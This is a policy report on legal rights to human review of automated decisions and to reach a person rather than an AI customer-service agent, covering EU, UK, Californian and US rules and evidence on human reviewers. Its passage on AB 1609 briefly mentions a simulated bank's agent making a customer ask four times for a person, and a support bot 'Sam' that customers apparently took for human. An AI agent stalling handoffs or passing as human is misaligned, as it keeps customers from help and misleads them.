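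The proposal would also make human intervention a more important safeguard, since more decisions could lawfully begin without a person. EDRi doubts that the safeguard would be adequate for this larger role, saying that human intervention in complex AI systems often comes late and that the reviewer may have little information, time or authority. The proposal does not define human intervention any more precisely.

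SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports on a joint opinion about the package, issued in February 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies assessed whether the proposal would really simplify compliance and protect people's rights, and they had serious concerns about some of the changes to data protection law.

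### Where the proposal stands

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed at first to have dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. After the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text in February 2026, EDRi wrote in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal was "no longer present".

In June, a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restored the wording about a right not to be subject to an automated decision. It also kept the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision. However, its recital still said that a company may automate a decision that a person could also make. The member states had therefore met EDRi's weaker objection but largely left its stronger one unanswered.

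Negotiations continued after June, and the member states' ambassadors agreed on a revised text on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides must then negotiate a final text, so the present Article 22 still applies and its wording could change again.

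In the same package, the Commission wants to let companies refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Irene wants to know why the company froze her account so that she can get her money back, which a company could call another purpose. The June draft would instead require an abusive intention, such as that of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive, so this version would protect Irene better if she had to ask several times.

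Germany also proposed letting data protection authorities close minor cases and spend more time on serious ones, because complaints are increasing quickly and the authorities lack the staff to handle them all. But an authority could easily close a complaint about a 40-euro refund as minor, even if it was the first sign of a fault affecting thousands of customers.

### Rights under other laws

The EU's AI Act adds two individual rights. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with the law. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply even when a person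 made the final decision.

Article 86 applies only to a list of high-risk systems, and it does not provide a human reviewer. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, so the article could help a claimant. The list also includes credit scoring but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, so the article probably would not cover Irene's freeze. Ordinary refunds are not on the list.

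The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these rights and for most of its rules on high-risk systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that a separate part of the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postpones deadlines in the Act. The rules for the listed high-risk systems now apply from December 2027. Article 86 depends on those systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

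Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, removed the general requirement to fit one of three exceptions. Operators may now make significant decisions by software alone in more situations, though tight limits remain for sensitive data. In return, they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so having an employee merely approve the agent's choice should not exempt an operator from these duties. The duties still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so the buyer of the cracked lamp would have the same difficulty in Britain.

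California's privacy regulator has set rules for businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. These businesses must give people notice beforehand, explain their use of the technology on request and generally let people opt out. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

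A business does not have to offer the opt-out for a decision if it lets people appeal that decision to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn it. If Irene's payment company served her in California, it might well prefer this option. It could keep using software to check for theft at any hour, as long as it employed someone who could read her lease and release the money.

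## Consumer rules on reaching a person

Consumer rules on customer service usually require less of companies than a right to review does. They guarantee that a customer can talk to a person, but not that the person can fix the problem. However, they can apply to a late parcel as well as a frozen account, and some set a deadline in minutes, while the GDPR gives companies a month to respond to a request.

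### Contact without a changed outcome

Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp asks for a person and reaches an employee ten minutes later. She reads the AI agent's refusal on her screen and repeats it to him. The shop has now complied with a rule that only guarantees contact with a person. She can look at his photograph of the crack and approve the refund only if the shop has given her the power to do so.

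Letting users reach a person can still help the operator find faults sooner, because more complaints get through. But employees have to write down what callers tell them, and someone has to compare the notes.

Contact rules and Article 22 of the GDPR also protect different people. The lamp buyer probably can't use Article 22, but a consumer rule could cover him. Irene may be able to use Article 22, but a consumer rule probably wouldn't cover her, because EU law generally defines a consumer as an individual acting outside their trade and she uses her account to run an upholstery business.

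### What California's AB 1609 requires

California's chatbot bill, AB 1609, became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide to let customers ask for a person, in ordinary words or through a menu, on every customer service channel.

The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. Once she has reached someone, it must try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and her total wait under an hour. These duties apply during regular business hours, and the 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail.

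The 15 minutes start when the customer makes the request. In the simulated bank described earlier, a customer had to ask four times before the agent could transfer her. An AI agent in California could still try to change a customer's mind, but the time it spent doing so would arguably count toward the business's 15 minutes.

AB 1609 also forbids businesses from presenting their chatbots as human, and requires a clear notice if a reasonable customer is likely to be misled. Cursor's customers would have learned from such a notice that "Sam" was not a person. New York City's consumer department has proposed a similar rule, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. It would treat the use of a chatbot or phone menu as a deceptive trade practice unless the business tells consumers at the start that they are not dealing with a human. A notice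 helps people who don't realise they need to ask for a person, but it doesn't help Irene, who has already asked.

If Irene lived in California, she could probably talk to an employee before her rent was due. The law defines a customer as a natural person whose account address is in the state, whether or not she uses the account for work. But the law exempts channels meant solely for business-to-business communication, so the payment company might reply that it serves traders through a separate line.

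The employee may not be able to release her $9,000. Under AB 1609, a customer service agent is any natural person who provides service or support as an employee, contractor or representative of the business. The law doesn't require that person to see Irene's file, know about the address rule or have the power to lift the freeze, so a contractor reading from a script would qualify. California would give her quick access to a person, while Article 22, where it applies, gives her someone with authority to act, but possibly weeks too late.

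### Who gets no help from it

The law covers only private businesses, so it would not help a person with a benefit claim. It also exempts hospitals (even for billing and appointments), credit reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules.

AB 1609 also leaves out many social media users, because it excludes services that offer both a free version and a paid upgrade. Facebook, with its paid Meta Verified subscription, seems to fit that description. Someone in California who lost a 20-year-old account, as Jasmine Ault did in Toronto, would probably have no right under this law to reach a person.

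Another exception could remove the right when customers need it most. A business does not violate the law if unforeseen circumstances beyond its control or an emergency prevents it from complying, and the listed emergencies include information technology outages. Suppose a bad software update takes down the payment company's systems and wrongly freezes 10,000 accounts in one morning. The company could have trouble answering all the calls and might claim the exception. A prosecutor could object that the company caused the outage, but the exception for outages doesn't expressly depend on who caused them.

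### From five minutes to a good-faith effort

The bill began as a bare statement that the legislature intended to regulate customer service. The first version with specific duties required large online businesses to provide a person within five minutes. It also required a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach one and allowed the state's Attorney General to write detailed regulations.

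Legislators then raised the limit to 15 minutes and removed the complaint process. The same amendment made the bill stricter in one respect by extending penalties to businesses without a "pattern or practice" of violations. The next version required businesses only to make a good-faith effort to provide a person. It also halved the maximum penalty for a first violation, to $5,000, and removed the Attorney General's power to write regulations. A further amendment let a business offer an appointment instead of an immediate connection.

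Some later changes were only a few words long. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes the bill's 25 June version, which called for a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to request a person. The enacted law requires only a simple way. A customer who types "agent" should still reach a person, but the business has more freedom to leave the option off the screen.

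The June version also said that a business with no telephone service on 1 January 2026 did not have to start one. The enacted law changes the date to 1 January 2027, so a company that closes its phone line in the last weeks of 2026 won't have to reopen it, provided customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

The complaint process was probably the greatest loss for finding faults, because it could have given each business a record of the customers who asked for a person and didn't get one. Without it, the only trace of those customers may be a chat transcript that nobody reads.

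### Why a violation will be hard to prove

A business meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A 40-minute wait on a busy Monday is therefore not enough to prove a violation. A prosecutor would also have to show that the company's arrangements were unreasonable, which would probably require its staffing plans and call records. AB 1609 doesn't require companies to report their waiting times.

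Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so Irene could not sue under it and would have to persuade a prosecutor to take an interest. Prosecutors have many other things to do, and one customer's failure to reach a person will seldom seem urgent. They are more likely to act on hundreds of similar complaints, but customers may not know that they can complain to a prosecutor.

The penalty could be trivial or severe, depending on how a court counts violations, which the enacted text does not settle. The maximum is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company with $500 million in revenue would risk at most $5,000, or 0.001% of its revenue, if a badly designed chatbot counts as a single violation, but almost $10 million if 1,000 customers fail to get through to a person and each counts separately.

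### The case for the law

The western district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call centre workers, sponsored the bill. Its members stand to gain if companies must employ more people to answer customers, which is a reason to check the union's claims. Customers may also want a person to answer the phone.

The bill's author, Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur, argued that automated systems often fail to understand complex or sensitive problems, repeat scripted answers and cut people off. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Zbur said this can have serious consequences in housing, utilities, healthcare and travel. Unions supporting the bill added that people's health could suffer if they cannot reach a pharmacist. The final law helps less in these cases than a reader might expect from these arguments, because it exempts hospitals and some utilities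 and lets pharmacies comply by returning a call within one business hour.

The committee made an economic argument. A company saves money when it replaces an employee with a chatbot, but the customer may spend an hour on a problem that a person could have solved in five minutes. The company doesn't pay for that hour, so it has too little reason to avoid wasting the customer's time. This is a good argument for some kind of rule, but it supports better AI agents as much as more employees. The committee's claim that "everybody hates" chatbots is less measured.

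### Objections and replies

InternetWorks, an industry group, objected that the bill applied the same rules to a free app, a paid subscription, a business tool and an online marketplace. It also objected to strict deadlines, limits on hold times and mandatory phone support. The enacted law addresses much of this. It excludes services with a free version, exempts business-to-business channels and does not make a company without a phone line open one. The deadlines remain, but companies only have to make a good-faith effort to meet them.

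AB 1609 treats different services alike. Someone asking about a late order gets the same 15 minutes as someone whose savings are frozen. The White House blueprint of 2022 would have provided more human help where more was at stake. A company can still handle urgent cases first, but AB 1609 gives it no extra reason to do so.

Companies also object to such rules because of the cost, most of which comes from staffing. Suppose 100 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes 12 minutes on average. That is 20 hours of work every hour, so 20 employees would have no slack and the queue would keep growing. Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang.

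| Employees | Customers who wait more than 15 minutes | Customers who wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 22% | 50% |
| 22 | 5% | 25% |
| 23 | 1% | 12% |
| 25 | under 1% | 3% |

If the company wants no more than about one customer in twenty to miss the deadline, it needs 22 employees for a 15-minute limit and 25 for a five-minute limit. In this example, the original five-minute duty would have required only three more employees than the final one, which already requires 22 to talk to these customers. The formula assumes that requests arrive at a steady average rate and nobody hangs up, so a real company would need more staff at busy times.

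A company can reduce that price by raising its containment rate, either by improving its AI agent or by making a person harder to reach. AB 1609 limits the second method.

Even an AI agent that follows its instructions perfectly will freeze Irene's account if the instructions contain the address rule, so customers may still have reason to ask for a person. Some people in the industry think they soon won't. The committee quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that an AI system answering customer support calls "does not make mistakes". The models that Dialpad tested made many, though newer ones are better. If customers do stop asking for a person, the law will cost companies very little.

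### A narrower rule for food delivery

California's AB 578, which took effect in January 2026, requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't resolve their problem. It also entitles customers to a full refund if the order never arrives or the platform delivers the wrong one.

The refund makes this law stronger than AB 1609 within its small area. A customer whose dinner went to another address doesn't depend on the employee's discretion, because the employee only has to establish what happened and the law determines the outcome. Legislators can write such a rule for a missing dinner because the facts are simple and the right remedy is obvious. They would struggle to write one for accounts like Irene's, because thieves really have taken over some of them.

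### Financial services in the EU

EU Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, such as an online loan or insurance policy. If the company uses online tools such as a chatbot, a consumer can ask for a person before agreeing to the contract. Afterwards, she has this right only "in justified cases". The person must speak to her in the same language as the information she received before the contract.

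The directive uses the GDPR's term "human intervention" for a weaker right, which is part of its rules on explaining a contract adequately. A company can comply by providing an employee who explains what an insurance policy excludes, even if she has no power to change the policy or pay a claim. The directive also sets no deadline in minutes or days.

A frozen account seems to be a justified case, but companies may disagree, and the phrase leaves a lot for national authorities and courts to decide. A pensioner locked out of a savings account she opened online would have a reasonable claim to speak to a person. Irene probably wouldn't, since she isn't acting as a consumer. More specific EU rules on a financial product can also take precedence over the directive.

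Some press reports made consumers' new rights sound much broader than they were. In July 2026, Wilson wrote on the website of the Irish radio station Newstalk that shoppers would soon have the right to ask for human help (*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*). The directive does not give that right to someone who buys shoes or a lamp.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's 2024 review of EU consumer law found that consumers had no cross-sector right to demand human contact, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. Companies could not make a chatbot their only contact channel. EU law already required online sellers to provide a telephone number and an email address, but a telephone number doesn't guarantee that a person will answer.

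The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would fill most of this gap if it became law. Kitson's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (2026) reports that consumers would have a right to communicate with a human customer service representative. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) adds that companies could keep their chatbots, but would have to give existing customers who cannot find a solution to their problem the option of speaking to real staff.

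Under that limit, someone has to decide whether the customer has found a solution, whereas in California a request for a person is enough. A European company could program its AI agent to offer a person only when it has no more answers to give, and an agent that has told the lamp buyer "your claim has been reviewed" may treat the problem as solved. The right would be much more useful if the customer decided whether the problem was solved.

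The words "existing customers" could arguably also exclude someone whose account the company has just closed, although she has more reason than most to want to reach a person. Some limit is sensible, so that a company doesn't have to provide staff for everybody who browses its website. Parliament and the member states could keep that limit but include former customers whose complaint concerns the time when they had an account.

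Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, welcomed the right in a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026). Her example was a passenger who wants compensation for a cancelled flight, gets stuck in a loop with a chatbot and gives up. Reaching a person could be quite effective here, because EU law sets the amounts of compensation and an employee mainly needs to check the flight and the reason for the cancellation.

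This right is easy to confuse with the proposal's rules on AI agents that make purchases for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes these rules, which are in Article 26. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some of them or none. If the software's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, the software would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. Because these rules cover agents that act for the consumer, they would not help a customer get past a company's agent to a person.

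EU enforcement could be much tougher than California's. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace 27 sets of national rules on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation that applies directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. For infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or 30 million euros for a company with a turnover of 500 million.

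A breach of any duty in the proposal's new chapter on digital fairness would also count as an unfair practice in itself. An authority would not have to meet the general test, which requires it to show that a practice was likely to distort consumers' economic decisions. This would be hard to show when customers cannot reach an employee, because they usually try to do so only after they have paid.

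The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. The right to reach a person may remain in the text fairly easily, since the criticism that The Brussels Times reports from members of Parliament concerns other matters, such as addictive design and dynamic pricing.

### Federal proposals in the United States

The US federal government has discussed the problem for several years without creating a general right to reach a person. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*. It estimated that 37% of the population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022 and found that the ten largest commercial banks all had one. The bureau warned that customers could get stuck in loops without reaching a person, and that a bank could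 break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction.

The report described existing law and created no new duties. In August 2024, President Joe Biden's administration announced plans to act against what it called customer service "doom loops". The bureau was to write rules for banks, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and internet companies, was to consider similar rules for those companies. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the federal efforts as unsuccessful.

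Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act. According to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would require companies to tell customer service callers whether an AI system is answering and whether the person or system is outside the country. Customers would have the right to an immediate transfer to a human agent in the United States. Companies would have to certify their compliance each year, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the rules.

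Unlike AB 1609, the bill would require an annual certificate, which would give the regulator information that doesn't depend on complaints. But the bill is at least as much about jobs as about customers. Senator Gallego's office's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025) begins with the consequences for employers that move call centre work abroad. They would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice and would appear on a public list. Listed companies could not receive federal grants or guaranteed loans. An employee in Ohio would satisfy the bill even without full access to Irene's account, while one in Manila with full access would not, although that employee could help her more.

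The senators introduced the bill on 29 July 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day (GovInfo, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). LegiPlex's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists a companion bill in the House of Representatives but no later progress in the Senate. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

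### How the rules compare

California's general law, the EU's financial services directive and the federal bill differ most in their deadlines and enforcement. None of them requires that the person a customer reaches be able to change the outcome.

| | AB 1609 (California) | Directive 2023/2673 (EU) | Keep Call Centers in America Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Californian customers of businesses with more than $500 million in revenue | Consumers who buy financial services at a distance | Consumers who contact customer service |
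| Trigger | A request | A request before the contract, or afterwards in justified cases | A request |
| Time limit | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or give an appointment within one business day | No fixed limit | Immediate transfer |
| Authority of the person reached | None required | Able to explain the contract | Must be in the United States, with no stated power to change the outcome |
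| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation | Set by national law | Set by federal trade law |
| Who may sue | Public prosecutors | Depends on national law | Federal Trade Commission |

### Evidence of effect

These rules are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. AB 1609 has not taken effect, the federal bill is stuck in committee, and the EU directive has applied for less than six months. Kitson reports a Commission estimate that manipulative sales practices cost EU consumers 10.3 billion euros a year. That figure covers hidden fees, subscription traps and similar tactics, so it doesn't measure what consumers lose when they can't reach a person.

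A regulator could test compliance quite cheaply by having people contact a company at different times of day, ask for a person and record how long they wait. It would learn more by giving some callers a real error to report, such as a double charge, and checking whether the company corrected it. A company whose staff answer at once but cannot fix anything would pass a test that measured only waiting times.

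In a company's 2024 poll of 594 consumers, cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. But no more than 28% of that group said they would wait longer than five minutes. People may be more patient when $9,000 is at stake than when they answer a survey, and AI assistants have improved since 2024. Still, many customers could give up well before California's 15-minute deadline, even when the business complies with the law. An appointment may suit them better than waiting in a queue.

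## Whether a human reviewer corrects the error

Suppose Irene gets an appointment with an employee who can release her money. The employee may read the AI agent's note about a new address and a large payment, find it convincing and leave the account frozen. Every right to reach a person relies on that person noticing what the agent got wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, access to the full record, enough time, independence from the first decision, and an employer that doesn't punish people for disagreeing with the software. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a case where some of these were missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers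 had the authority to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

An employer can punish employees for disagreeing with the software without meaning to. If an employee releases Irene's $9,000 and she turns out to be a thief, a manager can trace the loss to that employee. If the employee keeps an honest customer's money frozen, the customer bears most of the loss and the manager may never hear of it. So an employee who is unsure will find it safer to agree with the software.

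Targets can have the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has an oversight principle that employees judged on how many cases they close should not suffer in their careers for taking longer to override a decision. The EDPS says many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

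A reviewer who reads the software's conclusion first will find it hard to judge the case independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that check software for security flaws, cites research in which people relied less on a system's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. At the payment company, an employee could read the lease and the hotel's order and write down a decision before opening the agent's assessment. For important decisions, the EDPS suggests that two people judge the case without knowing each other's answers, though this roughly doubles the cost.

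### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some leave the final decision to a person, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

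An agency can get around the restriction on fully automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Giving that employee real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to both override and follow algorithms when they shouldn't. Policies that demand meaningful oversight don't define it, and the usual ways of achieving it work poorly. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to software but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, but considers it an exception.

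Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

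The EDPS agrees with much of this diagnosis, but concludes that organisations should give reviewers better conditions and treat them as one safeguard among several. Green also says the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in public, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval before using it.

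The remaining disagreement is about how much it would help to improve the conditions reviewers work under. Green expects some improvement but doubts that training and design can fully fix the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch the mistakes. This argument is strong for predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, but weaker for appeals. Irene's reviewer can telephone the hotel and the landlord, so they don't have to be better than software at spotting thieves from payment patterns.

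Most of Green's evidence concerns people who see a recommendation at the moment of decision, so it is a stronger argument against having an employee approve every freeze than against having one investigate the freezes that customers dispute. Green's objection that human review gives faulty systems legitimacy applies to both. The payment company could reverse forty freezes on appeal, leave the address rule in place, and cite the appeals as proof that its customers are safe.

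### What experiments have found

Experiments show that reviewers make both of the mistakes Green describes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend money to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. About a third decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which system they had.

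The participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Even when a system clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory system still influenced them. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory system favoured men. They rejected a lot of advice, but their decisions were still biased, so how often a reviewer disagrees with the software is a poor measure of how many errors the reviewer corrects.

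Other people accept too many wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India on subjects they already knew, using questions with clear answers, such as when a child should have a vaccination. The workers followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so they could evidently tell the difference to some extent but still accepted most of the errors.

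The effort a correction takes also affects whether reviewers make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an employee can confirm a freeze with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval to lift it, more wrongful freezes will probably stay in place. The company could require a short written reason for either decision.

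Real employees may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in nine studies and none in four. The participants in those four were experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many participants in the other studies were paid online workers who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had no stake in the answer.

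But expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI system's errors. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. None of these experiments included an angry customer who could show the reviewer documents, so they are weaker evidence about appeals than about routine approval.

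### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

American health insurance provides evidence about real appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are the private version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They often require a patient's doctor to get approval before they will pay for a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a study by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

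Roughly 380,000 of 470,000 appeals succeeded. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate those from the ones people reviewed, so they don't measure how often AI is wrong. They do show that appeals can change many decisions.

Some of the reversals may not have corrected an error. KFF points out that the insurer may have been wrong to deny the original request, or the request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. Either way, the patient may have waited longer for treatment. If missing documents are the problem, the insurer could avoid many appeals by asking for them before it denies a request.

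KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so it doesn't show that the rate fell from 81%. Among the six, Kaiser Permanente overturned 40% of the denials that patients appealed, and Centene overturned more than 90%. Centene may make more mistakes, have more generous reviewers or receive stronger appeals, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so a rate of 0% may mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

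The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may examine appeals more carefully if they know an outsider could check their answer. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Private plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace don't have this automatic step. The Medicaid plans overturned only 47% of denials on appeal, and the marketplace plans only 43%. The programmes serve different patients, so automatic outside review may not explain the whole gap with Medicare Advantage.

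### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Reviewers see only the denials that somebody appealed, so if they overturn 80% of those, it does not follow that 80% of all denials were wrong. In the table, two invented insurers each deny 1,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and overturn 80 denials, always correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Correct denials | 800 | 200 |
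| Share of wrong denials appealed | 40% | 10% |
| Share of correct denials appealed | 2.5% | 10% |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 | 20 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate among all denials | 20% | 80% |

Insurer A's patients are good at recognising a wrong denial, so most patients with a wrong denial appeal and few others do. Insurer B's patients appeal at the same rate whether the denial was right or wrong, so the appeals are a representative sample of all its denials. The odds that an appealed denial is wrong equal the odds for all denials multiplied by the ratio of the appeal rate for wrong denials to the appeal rate for right ones. For insurer A, the odds are 1 to 4 among all denials and the ratio is 16, so the odds among appeals are 4 to 1.

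About 9% of all Medicare Advantage denials are overturned on appeal. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. To narrow that range, somebody would have to check a random sample of the unappealed denials.

A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. If employees overturn 5% of an AI agent's decisions, the agent may be very accurate, or the employees may approve almost everything whether or not it is right. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how often the recommendations were right.

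One way to find out is to test the reviewers. Some airport scanners add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then show screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The payment company could mix invented cases into its real appeals, some with a wrongful freeze and some with a thief, and count how many of each the reviewers get right.

### Assessors who cannot override the tool

In Australia's home care programme for older people, Support at Home, trained assessors meet applicants, ask about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enter the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool's algorithm then assigns a level of funding. Liao, writing for the website Aged Care Guide, says assessors cannot change that level even when they judge it clinically wrong.

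An official guide from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). The government removed this power before the programme began on 1 November that year. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision dated from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. So the guide seems to have described a power the government had already decided to remove.

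The health department says the tool is not AI and simply applies published rules. An advantage of fixed rules is that two people who give the same answers get the same funding, whoever assesses them. Discretion can also be unfair. Green cites research showing that American judges who used risk scores often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

The department also attributes wrong results to the information assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It has since decided to let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but experts consider this a workaround, according to the same publication's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

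Editing the answers helps if an assessor has recorded that a woman can climb stairs when she can't, but there is nothing to correct if a man's answers are all accurate and the rules fail to account for his circumstances. An assessor could still get him a suitable level of care by replacing a true answer with a false one, but anyone who later studied the records would find no sign that the rules had failed him.

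The Medical Republic reports that the tool has assigned some people less support than they already had. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *aged care assessment manual* (2026) provides for reassessments, but a fixed rule will give the same result every time an assessor applies it to the same answers. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* says the Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints about the tool.

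### A second AI system as reviewer

If human reviewers are rushed, inconsistent and afraid of their managers, a second AI system might do the job better. It could read Irene's lease in seconds at any hour, career worries would not affect its decisions, and it could check the five-hundredth appeal of the day as carefully as the first.

There is some evidence for this view. Green, a critic of government algorithms, cites studies in which algorithms made predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Most of the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment would also have done better by following the software. But those systems made statistical predictions from a few facts about each person, a very different task from judging a complaint. The evidence that language models judge evenly is mixed. The AI judges in Dialpad's tests graded the same agent very differently,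 so a customer's chances on appeal could depend on which model the operator had bought.

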